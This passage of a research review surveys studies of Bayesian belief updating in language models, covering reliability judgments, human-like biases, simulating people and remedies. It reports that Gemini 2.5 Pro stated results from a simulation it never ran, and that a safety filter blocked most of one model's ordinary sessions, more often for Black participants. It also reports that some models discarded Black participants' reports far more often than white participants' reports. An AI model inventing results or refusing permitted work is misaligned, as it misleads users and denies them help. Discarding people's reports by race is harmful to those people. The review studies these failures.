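Arnold and colleagues gave the models the contents of the urns, the prior and the colour of one chip. A simulated participant then reported the colour of another chip, adding "I'm not sure how much that tells us, though." The reports were true 80 per cent of the time, but the models were not given this figure. Each model estimated the participant's reliability and then gave its final belief about the urn.

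The researchers tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, four of them at both low and high reasoning effort, making ten set-ups. In nine, the models combined the evidence almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, given the reliability they had stated. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose final belief was off by more than 0.25 in log-odds (about six percentage points near the middle of the scale) in a fifth of sessions. For the other models, any remaining error had to come from how they judged the participant.

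### How the reporter's description changed the answer

Arnold and colleagues ran 6,600 sessions in which they changed only a short description of the participant. They used 22 descriptions, such as "a Black male professor" or "another participant, who is left-handed". The models often gave a reliability of exactly 50 per cent, which means ignoring the report, but almost never gave one between 50 and 60. The researchers therefore treat 50 per cent as a refusal to assess the participant rather than as mild distrust.

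The table compares results for Black and white participants, averaged over five descriptions of each. The last two columns give the average reliability in the sessions where the model did not discard the report. All figures are percentages.

| | Discarded: Black | Discarded: white | Reliability: Black | Reliability: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34 | 13 | 84 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46 | 9 | 85 | 81 |
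| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35 | 47 | 99 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high effort | 30 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 73 | 93 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 15 | 13 | 79 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39 | 29 | 78 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0 | 0 | 92 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0 | 0 | 91 | 86 |

Luna at high effort discarded reports from Black participants five times as often as reports from white participants. When it did assess participants, it rated Black participants as slightly more reliable, so an audit that excluded the discarded reports would show a slight bias in their favour. Across all sessions, its average estimate of reliability was 69 per cent for Black participants and 78 per cent for white participants. The correct figure was 80 per cent for both.

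The gap did not appear in every model. Terra at low effort discarded more reports from white participants, Opus discarded none, and Haiku and Sonnet showed no significant racial difference in the main comparison. The tenth set-up, Claude Fable 5.1, is missing from the table because a safety filter blocked 54 per cent of its sessions before it could answer. The filter blocked 66 per cent of sessions with Black participants and 41 per cent of those with white participants.

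Models also discarded more reports when the participant's description had nothing to do with race (tall, left-handed or late) than when there was no description. Luna at high effort discarded reports from "Indigenous" participants more often than reports from "Black" participants, but it mentioned the participant's identity in only 3 per cent of the "Indigenous" discards, compared with 65 per cent of the "Black" ones.

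### Is 50 per cent a mistake?

The models' most common justification was the lack of a track record for the participant. This can lead to a figure of 50 per cent, because someone who considers every reliability from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely should use the average, which gives the report no weight. That is consistent with Bayes' rule, but it is a strange prior for ordinary people reporting the colour of a chip, since it makes habitual liars as likely as habitual truth-tellers.

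The differences between descriptions are harder to defend, because a model with no evidence about two participants' honesty has no reason to discard one person's report more often than the other's. The prompt may have encouraged the figure of 50 per cent by defining it as "no information". When the researchers removed that definition, models discarded fewer reports, but the racial gap remained, at 27 per cent against 3 per cent.

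Instructions made the problem worse. At low effort, Luna discarded 34 per cent of reports from Black participants and 13 per cent from white participants. After a warning that the reports were not always accurate, it discarded 72 and 37 per cent. The warning should have only slightly lowered Luna's estimates of the reports' reliability. When told to treat the participant's description as irrelevant, Luna discarded between 63 and 93 per cent of reports in every group, including participants with no description.

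### Learning whom to trust

Arnold and colleagues then tested how five set-ups responded to a participant's track record. The same participant made a report in each of twelve rounds, and after each round the model learned whether the report was true and received a score for its estimate of the participant's reliability. Luna, at low effort, raised its estimate from 51 to 76 per cent. It followed the same rule that *BayesBench* used for coin flips, which adds one imaginary true report and one imaginary false one to the record. By the twelfth round, the model has seen the outcomes of eleven reports, and if 80 per cent were true, the rule gives 75 per cent. Luna therefore updated almost perfectly from a very cautious prior. Opus started higher, at 90 per cent for a Black participant and 82 for a white one, and lowered its estimates as false reports accumulated. By the last rounds, the racial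 gap was below two percentage points in four of the five set-ups.

The difference came from the record of which reports were true, not from the scoring. When the researchers scored Luna's estimates without revealing that record, Luna discarded almost every report in the first round and kept its estimate at 50 per cent throughout. In most conversations, too, the model is never told whether the user's last claim was true. It may have only a description of the speaker, which can also be false, as in experiments that give AI judges false notes attributed to experts.

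## Are the models' errors the same as human errors?

Conservatism, base-rate neglect and primacy were names for human errors before researchers applied them to language models. Each name describes a pattern in answers, and two reasoners can produce the same pattern for different reasons. The difference in reasons matters most to researchers who want to run experiments on models instead of people.

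### What would make a bias human-like?

A model's bias could resemble a human one in four respects:

- **Direction:** the model errs on the same side as people do.
- **Size:** it errs by about as much, and its answers vary about as much.
- **Conditions:** the bias appears, grows and disappears in the same circumstances.
- **Cause:** the same process produces it.

Matching direction is weak evidence that the errors are alike in other ways. An evidence coefficient can only be too high or too low, so a model whose errors had nothing to do with people's would still match their direction about half the time. Errors of the same size can also arise in different ways. Suppose a reasoner solves the bookbag problem perfectly half the time, answering 0.97, and loses track of the chips the other half, answering 0.5. Its average answer is 0.73, a typical human answer, which gives an evidence coefficient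 of 0.3. But this reasoner either counts the chips correctly or ignores them, rather than consistently giving each one too little weight.

The experiments by Vitali and Banaji show that models' judgments can match people's in direction but vary with different conditions. Models and people both condemned Person X's use of base rates, but only people condemned it less for some jobs than for others. Whether the prompt mentioned the man or the woman first affected the models' ratings but not people's. In explaining their judgments, people often called Person X sexist, while the models tended to use words such as "outdated".

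### The same score by different routes

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 people with a wide range of models in a game with four buttons. Each press shows red or green, and one button shows red 90 per cent of the time while the others show it 50 per cent of the time. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button.

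Each button starts with a 25 per cent chance of being the biased one. A red from button A is 1.8 times as likely if A is biased (0.9 ÷ 0.5), so it raises the probability that A is biased to 37.5 per cent. A green is a fifth as likely if A is biased (0.1 ÷ 0.5), so it lowers that probability to about 6 per cent. The best strategy is always to press the available button most likely to be biased, and to name the most probable button at the end. It wins 67.8 per cent of games.

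Players can fall short of this by pressing the wrong buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they saw. The researchers separated the two by calculating how often an ideal reasoner would have won with each player's presses:

sampling loss = best possible success − ideal reasoner's success with the player's presses

inference loss = ideal reasoner's success with the player's presses − player's actual success

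People lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference. Models that reasoned at length lost an average of 5.1 through sampling and 2.9 through inference. The total losses were similar, at 7.3 points for people and 8.0 for the models, so comparing only final scores would have missed that people lost more through inference and the models lost more through sampling.

Wason's students went wrong by favouring confirming tests. Pressing the most probable button is also a confirming test, but in this game it is the best strategy, which may be why people sampled so well. The models in Jhaveri and colleagues' number game favoured confirming tests, as Wason's students did, but the models in the button game pressed the most probable button less often than people did.

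Guiomar and colleagues also followed the game round by round. With little reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence, and after 15 rounds the button it named had an average probability of 52 per cent. With extended reasoning, the average rose to 80 per cent. The researchers then fitted a formula in which early evidence can dominate ("stubborn") or fade ("forgetful"). With little reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B was stubborn and Gemini 2.5 Flash was forgetful, so the models shared no single bias to compare with the human one.

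In one game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then favoured A. With extended reasoning, gpt-oss 20B's internal activity moved from the pattern associated with C to the one associated with A, but with little reasoning it stayed near the pattern for C.

Extended reasoning brought both models' memory closer to even weighting, which the researchers describe as a shift towards human-like strategies. But people were already fairly close to the ideal on this measure, so almost any improvement would have looked like a move towards human behaviour.

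### 391 people and their simulated counterparts

Unlike the button game, questions of political and social opinion have no correct answer, but researchers can still compare a model's change in opinion with a particular person's. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments on the topic, and rated it again. The researchers then had six models simulate each participant, giving them the same comments and the person's first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores.

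Five of the six models showed no significant tendency to err in one direction, but this is a lenient test because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. GPT-5 Mini's average difference from the human ratings was only 0.01 points, yet its predictions were off by 0.82 points on average, the second-worst result. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was off by 0.64.

The models also changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Suppose one person in five moves by two points, while two simulated people in five move by one. The average change is 0.4 points in both groups, even though most of the real people ignore the comments and a few change their minds substantially. The simulated participants also ended up with fewer extreme views.

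The models also could not predict which comments people would find convincing. The correlation between their rankings and people's was close to zero for all six models. Some of this error was unavoidable, because the participants disagreed so much that nobody could have predicted an individual's ranking well. But the models also tended to rank the same comments highly whoever they were simulating.

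When the models had to predict a person's first rating from the other details, all six got the spread of opinions wrong, and their predictions of the second rating became significantly biased. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate in a simulation with many rounds, even if the first round uses real opinions, because each round starts from the previous round's output. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) repeated a study of how beliefs change in social networks with 12 models and found similar problems. The models were wrong about people's initial beliefs and conformed to those around them more than people did.

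### Beliefs and preferences

Besides the forecasting experiment, Bini and colleagues gave 12 models 16 classic questions from psychology, 100 times each. Ten concerned beliefs, including questions on base rates and sample size, and six concerned preferences. One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both certain options leave you with $1,500, and both gambles leave you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people nevertheless take the certain option in the first part and the gamble in the second.

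The researchers counted an answer as human-like if it was the irrational answer that most people give. For each of the four largest, most advanced models, the table shows how many questions got mostly rational answers and how many got mostly human-like ones.

| | Belief questions: mostly rational (of 10) | Preference questions: mostly human-like (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
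| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Smaller and older models were generally less rational about beliefs and less human-like in their preferences. The older Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on only two belief questions, and Claude 2 was mostly human-like on only one preference question. None of these models is recent, but if models have kept becoming more rational about beliefs, newer ones resemble people even less in their errors about probability.

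Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human approval made the larger models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improved their grasp of statistics, but they did not test either idea. Textbooks could also explain both trends. They usually print the correct answer to a probability problem next to the common mistake, but when they cover preferences, they describe what people choose. A model that had learned the textbooks thoroughly would therefore reason correctly about probability and still have human-like preferences.

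Prompts did little to correct the biases. Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs, and the second gain was only weakly significant. On three preference questions, the researchers also added a four-step procedure for calculating the best choice, which did not help. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points and raised the share of human-like ones by about 20. The researchers attribute this to information overload, but the summary may simply have cued the answers people give.

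### Biases on request

A prompt can also produce a bias deliberately. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, turned historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game. A model playing the court receives the evidence in three rounds and decides after each whether to convict. The prompt gives it a rule for updating its belief in the defendant's guilt. One of the rules mixes the correct posterior with the prior:

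stated belief = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × correct posterior

If χ is 0.75, a court that starts at 50 per cent and should reach 90 per cent will reach only 60, a bias called conservatism. Some other rules overweighted the evidence, as in Grether's regression with an evidence coefficient above 1. Others let the court's wish to keep its existing belief determine how much it updated.

The large models changed their behaviour as each rule predicts. When the evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first, GPT-5 convicted in 87 per cent of cases after the first round under Bayes' rule, but in only 26 per cent under the conservative rule. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, convicted at similar rates under the two rules, 47 and 41 per cent. Training three small models on the rules reduced their average error by about a quarter, even when χ and the coefficients were outside the range used in training.

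Even when told to use Bayes' rule, the models convicted more often if the prosecution's best evidence came first, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a primacy effect. This difference is an error only after the third round, when the court has seen the same evidence whichever order it came in.

The experiment also shows that similar behaviour need not have the same cause. With a suitable χ, GPT-5 could match human conservatism in direction and size, but it would be conservative because it was following instructions in the prompt.

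### Where do the errors come from?

When models show a bias without being asked to, there are several competing explanations. They may have learned it from biased human writing, or from training that rewards answers people like. It may be a by-product of how they predict tokens. They may also have memorised the famous experiments and be reproducing the published results.

Bose (2026) tested the memorisation explanation in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which people judge the length of lines after several others have all given the same wrong answer. About a third go along with the group. Bose ran the task with and without naming the experiment, and with the original lines or invented strings of symbols.

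OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never conformed, with either lines or symbols, when the prompt didn't name an experiment. When the prompt described the task as a replication of Asch's conformity experiment, the model conformed 83 per cent of the time with the lines and 39 per cent with the symbols. In its conforming answers, it gave the correct length and then overrode it. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in any version. The name may have led gpt-oss-120B to recall the published result, but Bose points out that it could also have worked as an instruction to conform.

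Memorisation cannot explain all the results, even in this one model. The sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a project because of money already spent, is just as famous but did not appear. Anchoring, the pull towards a number mentioned in the question, did not depend on the name. It was absent when the model knew the relevant fact and almost total when the quantity was invented. For an invented quantity, the number in the prompt was the only information available, so relying on it may have been reasonable.

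Chlon and colleagues traced order effects in language models to how the models track each token's position, which is the clearest evidence of a non-human cause. People have no equivalent mechanism, so the causes differ even when model and human order effects run in the same direction.

Evidence about the effect of later training has shifted. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found that three human biases were stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggested that this training was the cause. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by swapping instruction data between two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They started from versions that had only had their initial training on large amounts of text, then trained separate copies of each on its own instruction data and on the other's. If the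 instructions caused the biases, models that shared instruction data should have had similar biases.

Across 32 biases, the models instead resembled those that shared their initial training. One measure, on a scale from −1 to 1, covers whether a conclusion's believability affects judgments of an argument's logic. T5 and OLMo both started near zero on it, and instruction training moved T5 to 0.50 and OLMo to −0.32. After the swap, most versions kept the direction of their original model. Later training therefore seems to bring out biases whose direction depends largely on earlier training.

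That does not prove that human text is responsible. OLMo and T5 were trained on different text, but they also differ in their design and in how they learned to predict text. The grouping was also loose, scoring 0.10, where 1 means perfectly separate groups, compared with 0.03 for grouping by instruction data. Training the same model from scratch on different collections of text would be a cleaner test, but the researchers considered it too expensive. The results of Bini and colleagues also count against the simplest version of the human-text explanation, because larger models trained on more human writing made fewer human errors about beliefs.

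The swap did not test training on human approval, because the models learned from example answers rather than from people's ratings. Pohl and colleagues compared OLMo 3 at successive stages of its later training and found no general trend in how well it simulated people. Training on approval could still plausibly explain sycophancy, since people may reward agreement, but there is little reason to expect it to cause an error with poker chips.

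### Can models stand in for people?

Models do reproduce many human results. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) cites a project in which models replicated about 75 per cent of 156 experiments in psychology and management. But according to Pohl and colleagues, the effects in that project were consistently larger than in people. That may not matter to a researcher who only wants to know which of two versions of a questionnaire will get higher ratings, but it does matter to one who wants to estimate how many people a message will persuade.

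New questions are a harder test because models cannot draw on published results. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded moral scenarios and found that models' answers did not consistently change as people's did. Even Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments and meant to resemble them, showed this mismatch. It also performed near chance in the button game, far from human performance.

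For research on belief updating, a more capable model can be a worse substitute for human participants. Researchers cannot use a model that solves the Cab Problem correctly to learn how to explain base rates to people who get it wrong. They could instead give the model a rule estimated from human decisions. Cheng and colleagues estimated Grether's coefficients from the verdicts in 446 court sessions and put them in the prompt. The stronger models then matched the real verdicts about 5 to 9 per cent better than when they received a description of the judge's persona. But this method needs human data, which someone studying a new question would have to collect before the model could be useful.

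## What makes models update better?

A model can reach a wrong posterior because it miscalculates, uses the wrong likelihoods, or gives too much weight to its earlier belief. Researchers have tried letting models write out their reasoning or run code, training them on better examples, and doing the calculation outside the model. These remedies fix different failures, and some can make a model's answers worse.

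### Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld

Filbry and colleagues compared several remedies in two games in which a model gathers evidence and revises its beliefs after each piece.

In Twenty Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. The answer can be any animal, so the model keeps a list of candidates. After each reply, it rates how well every candidate fits all the replies so far. The researchers drop the candidates that fit badly, and the model suggests new ones. The ratings, rescaled to add up to 1, are the model's posterior. The reference posterior also comes from the model's own judgments, so the game tests whether the model is consistent with itself. The researchers ask it simpler questions about each candidate, such as how likely a "yes" to "Does it swim?" would be if the animal were a penguin, and multiply the probabilities together.

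ProteinWorld, the game with invented proteins, has an external answer to compare models' updates against. Each of its five worlds has eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. In the simple version, a formula gives the correct posterior. In the hard version, no formula works because a protein's attributes depend on one another in complicated ways and the measurements are noisy. The researchers approximate the posterior with the Monte Carlo method, simulating many random proteins of each kind.

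Two ideal reasoners, called oracles, serve as benchmarks for each model. The passive oracle gets the experiments the model chose, with their results, and updates by Bayes' rule. Any difference between its posterior and the model's is an updating error. The active oracle also chooses its own experiments, always picking the one expected to reduce its uncertainty most. For example, if the answer is one of eight equally likely animals, a yes-or-no question that splits them four and four removes one bit of uncertainty, while a question that singles out one animal removes only 0.54 bits on average. A model with wrong beliefs will tend to choose less informative experiments, so the gap between its final probability for the right answer and the active oracle's reflects both bad choices of experiment and bad updates.

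### What reasoning and code repaired

Five open models first had to give their probabilities without reasoning. All scored at least 30 percentage points below the active oracle in both games, and the weaker ones almost never identified the animal.

In the simple version of ProteinWorld, the better models sometimes assigned the wrong probability to the leading protein. In one example, four proteins were equally likely until a measurement practically ruled out two of them. The result was 29 times as likely if the protein was Xylocorein as if it was the other remaining candidate, so the correct posterior for Xylocorein was 0.967. Gemma 4 31B ruled out the right two proteins and favoured Xylocorein, but gave it a probability of only 0.643. This corresponds to an evidence coefficient of about 0.17, which is severe conservatism. In other cases, models gave the leading protein too much probability.

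With reasoning on, Gemma worked through the formula for each protein and answered 0.967. The three models with a reasoning mode computed the simple posteriors almost exactly, however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the active oracle. The remaining errors came from arithmetic slips or from running out of space before the last step. The models also rechecked correct answers for thousands of tokens, which would use a lot of compute in a long investigation. In Twenty Questions, reasoning narrowed the gap considerably, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

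Reasoning was not enough for the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly set up the problem and ruled out solving it with a formula. It then reported results from a simulation, which it had no way to run. The table shows its answers to one problem as percentages.

| | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10 | 55 | 37 | 36 |
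| Glycorectin | 1 | 45 | 21 | 22 |
| Luminase | 4 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Somatoplexin | 85 | 0 | 27 | 26 |

When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it stopped inventing results and approximated by hand. It often used a protein's average attributes and ignored how much they vary, so it gave zero probability to two proteins whose combined probability should have been 42 per cent. This kind of error is especially harmful in a long investigation, because under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

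Once Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a program that simulated a million proteins of each kind, and its answers differed from the correct ones by no more than sampling noise would explain. Over the whole set of problems, it matched the active oracle. On the hard problem, Gemma 4 31B identified that it could not run code and approximated the answer by hand instead of making up a simulation.

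ProteinWorld mainly tests calculation, because the prompt supplies the prior and everything needed to work out the likelihoods. Reasoning and code solve the calculation almost completely. A scientist may also have to estimate how probable a result would be under each hypothesis, and code alone does not solve that problem.

### Does the calculation need to happen outside the model?

Before reasoning models were common, researchers often had a model make only simple estimates and left the remaining calculations to a program. BED-LLM, a system published in 2026, plays Twenty Questions this way. The model proposes animals and questions, and estimates the chance of a "yes" for each animal. The program treats all the remaining animals as equally probable, calculates how informative each question would be, and picks the best one.

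Filbry and colleagues compared BED-LLM with a single prompt that asked a reasoning model to do all of this itself. With three recent open models, the single prompt identified the animal about as often as BED-LLM, and sometimes more often. The researchers conclude that such strict outside control may no longer be necessary.

The result supports a narrower conclusion, because the single prompt asked only for the next question. The comparison therefore shows how often the model found the animal but not whether its probabilities were right. BED-LLM also makes the crude assumption that all remaining animals are equally probable, so matching it is easier than matching an exact calculation. An outside record of the probabilities is still useful because people can inspect it and it carries over between conversations, where models were least consistent in the Dutch-book tests. Filbry and colleagues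 recommend keeping such a record while leaving the updating to the model.

### When exact calculation makes the answer worse

Calculating a posterior from a model's own estimates helps only if those estimates are good enough. Chen and colleagues studied this using the information processing gap, which measures how far an update departs from Bayes' rule.

The idea comes from a 1988 paper by Arnold Zellner, which *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) explains. Zellner treated updating as a process that takes in information, in the form of a prior and a likelihood, and puts out a posterior and an overall probability for the evidence. Each amount of information is a negative logarithm, averaged over the hypotheses using the reasoner's stated posterior as weights:

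input = average of (−log prior) + average of (−log likelihood)

output = average of (−log stated posterior) − log probability of the evidence

Subtracting the output from the input gives the gap:

gap = average of log(stated posterior ÷ posterior by Bayes' rule)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the model's answer and the reference swapped. It is zero only if the stated posterior is exactly what Bayes' rule gives, and positive otherwise. A positive gap means the update lost some of the information in the prior and likelihood, or added something that was in neither.

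Chen and colleagues compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates. Others followed a rule of thumb, and their updates often beat exact calculation, apparently because the models' own probabilities were wrong.

A variation on the Cab Problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the prompt says that 15 per cent of cabs are Green but does not give the witness's accuracy. The model assumes 95 per cent, when the true figure is 80. Under Bayes' rule, the model's numbers imply a 77 per cent chance that the cab was Green, while the correct answer is 41 per cent. If the model habitually moves only half as far as its numbers imply (an evidence coefficient of 0.5), it answers 43 per cent, which is nearly right. Its information processing gap is large, but its conservatism happens to offset its overconfidence in the witness. Correcting only the conservatism would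 make the answer much worse, raising it to 77 per cent.

Exact calculation sometimes does better than a model's direct answer. In Twenty Questions, the active oracle gave the right animal far more probability than the models did without reasoning, even though it used the models' own yes-or-no probabilities. Exact calculation also did better for most models on the diabetes records that Pal and colleagues used. Anyone planning to calculate outside a model should therefore first compare the calculated and direct answers on cases with known outcomes.

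### Teaching a model to imitate good guesses

Training can change how a model responds to evidence even when nobody states the likelihoods. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a flight-booking game. In each of five rounds, a simulated user chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's tastes stay fixed but are hidden from the model. The model recommends a flight, then learns which one the user chose.

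The Bayesian Assistant, an ideal reasoner, starts by treating all 624 possible sets of tastes as equally probable and updates after each choice. It picked the right flight 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45 to 51 per cent, and human participants from 39 to 47. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the game to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference.

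The researchers then used two methods to train three small models on example conversations. In oracle teaching, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In Bayesian teaching, it recommended the Bayesian Assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows percentage accuracy after the last round. The models trained only on flights.

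| | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights: Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights: Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights: Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels: Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels: Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels: Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Shopping: Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Shopping: Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
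| Shopping: Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

Models learn better from a teacher that makes mistakes than from one that is always right. Van Steenkiste and Linzen, two of the researchers, hypothesize in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that imitating the teacher's best guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain while it has little evidence.

Less noise in the examples probably helps too. Suppose that, given the evidence from one round, the next three flights have a 50, 30 and 20 per cent chance of being the correct answer. The first flight is then correct in only half of such conversations, and the model can't tell which half. The Bayesian Assistant names the first flight every time, so the link between evidence and answer is much easier to learn. With unlimited examples, a model trained on correct answers should in principle learn the same link, because it predicts choices best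 by giving each one its posterior probability. But the researchers used only ten conversations for each set of tastes.

Imitating a best guess does not teach the model that the first flight's chance was only 50 per cent. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same models, found that the models gave their chosen flight more probability than the Bayesian Assistant did. The models' token probabilities are therefore a poor guide to how uncertain they should be.

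### How far the teaching carries

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with features such as price and distance from the centre. The shopping task is a harder test of transfer, because it uses descriptions of real products and shoppers' possible preferences are hard to list in full. Bayesian teaching still helped, although models trained directly on shopping did better.

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. The untrained models did well from the start, probably because many people's preferences are predictable (most prefer cheap flights), but did not improve over the rounds. The models with Bayesian teaching improved and even outperformed the Bayesian Assistant, which assumed that users always choose according to their tastes. The participants did not always do so.

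All these tasks involve inferring someone's tastes from their choices. The experiments don't show whether the training would help a model interpret a medical test or weigh a witness's testimony. The researchers also did not train large models or reasoning models this way.

### Did the training improve the beliefs or their use?

A trained model might recommend better flights because it has better beliefs about the user or because it uses its beliefs better. Tsvilodub and colleagues separated these two explanations in Gemma 2 9B. They used probes to read the model's beliefs about the user's tastes from its internal state, then calculated which flight was best according to those beliefs.

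The model trained with Bayesian teaching agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84 per cent of the time. Calculating its recommendations from its beliefs, outside the model, raised agreement only to 86 per cent. Its remaining errors therefore seem to lie mostly in its beliefs, although the probes may also have measured those beliefs imperfectly. For the model trained on correct answers, the same calculation raised agreement from 69 to 78 per cent, so that model held useful information that its recommendations did not reflect.

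A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also altered the beliefs directly. For example, they could push the internal state towards the pattern for a user who strongly prefers low prices, and check whether the recommendation changed only when it should. A model unaffected by the alteration would score 50 per cent. The model with Bayesian teaching scored 77 per cent, and the model without it scored 52 per cent. When the researchers gave the second model the belief patterns of the first, its score rose to 61 per cent. Better beliefs helped, but part of the advantage came from how the Bayesian-taught model used them.

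### Better beliefs without better decisions

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a similar separation for decisions in which mistakes have stated costs. They split the cost of a bad decision into two parts:

total loss = loss from the wrong belief + loss from not acting on the stated belief

Suppose a false hail warning causes a loss of 2 and a missed storm causes a loss of 8, so a forecaster should issue a warning if the probability of hail is above 20 per cent. The correct probability is 15 per cent, but a model gives 30. If the model acts on that belief and issues a warning, the average loss is 1.70 (0.85 × 2), compared with 1.20 (0.15 × 8) for no warning. The wrong belief therefore adds 0.50 to the loss. If the model gives 30 per cent but issues no warning, not acting on its stated belief changes the loss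 by −0.50, so the two mistakes cancel and the total added loss is zero.

In the main test, models saw a table of past cases and estimated the probability of an outcome in a new one. When the cases had no features or only one, several leading models with reasoning, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made no mistakes that led to losses. With five features, there were losses, mostly because the models' beliefs were wrong. Some of these losses may reflect a reasonable difference in interpretation. Only the number of active features mattered in the data, but the prompt did not say so, and the losses shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the answers by which features were active.

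Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 lost mostly because it did not act on its stated beliefs. Even when the prompt gave it the probability, it chose the action with the lower expected cost only 87 to 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on this task, on forecasting hail, and on judging clinical notes. The hail problems came from a system Ward Edwards helped design in the 1990s. Rewarding accurate beliefs improved the model's beliefs, but improved its decisions much less when the researchers asked for them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but left stated beliefs almost as inaccurate as before. Splitting the training between the two rewards improved both beliefs and decisions, and the gains carried over to costs the model had not trained on.

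### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several guesses from the same person can be more accurate than taking one, so researchers have tried asking a model for several estimates at once. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this on six set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tasks covered base rates, anchoring, hindsight and other biases. The model gave either one estimate or five weighted estimates, which a program averaged.

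The data confirmed the direction of 11 of the 45 predictions fixed in advance. Only one effect reached the minimum size Jhang had set for an effect that mattered, and it was harmful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became less certain of outcomes after being told in the prompt that they had happened.

A later experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. On problems that called for Bayes' rule, asking for five weighted estimates instead of five unweighted ones raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights rather than a plain average of the same five numbers reduced the error by only 0.05 points. Having the model work through the arithmetic in a few short steps brought its error close to the minimum.

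Averaging removes errors that differ between estimates, but when a model writes five estimates in one answer, the earlier ones can influence the later ones. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a direct answer of 2 per cent, and its five estimates, which ranged from 0.5 to 5 per cent, averaged 1.9 per cent. If a model leaves out the base rate, it may do so in all five estimates, and averaging would not remove that error.

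### Which remedy suits which failure?

The best way to fix arithmetic errors is to have the model reason in writing, and run code when a problem has no formula. The evidence is strong because ProteinWorld has known answers and performance improved sharply when the researchers let the model use each ability. A user who wants a simulated result should check that the model actually ran the simulation.

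Correcting wrong likelihoods requires better information, such as a test's measured error rate or a witness's track record. Doing the calculation exactly in code won't fix a bad estimate, and it can make the answer worse by removing a bias that was offsetting the error. Training on cases with known probabilities can also improve a model's beliefs, as Sun and colleagues found, but only within the range of problems they tested.

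Failure to update is harder to diagnose, because a model that ignores new evidence and one that cannot interpret it may give the same answer. Overreaction is also easy to mistake for entrenchment. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, prior knowledge gave reasoning models only a small and unreliable advantage, which entrenchment might have explained. But the models' beliefs moved too much. The first results seemed to overwrite most of what they had believed, so training them to update more would have made the problem worse.

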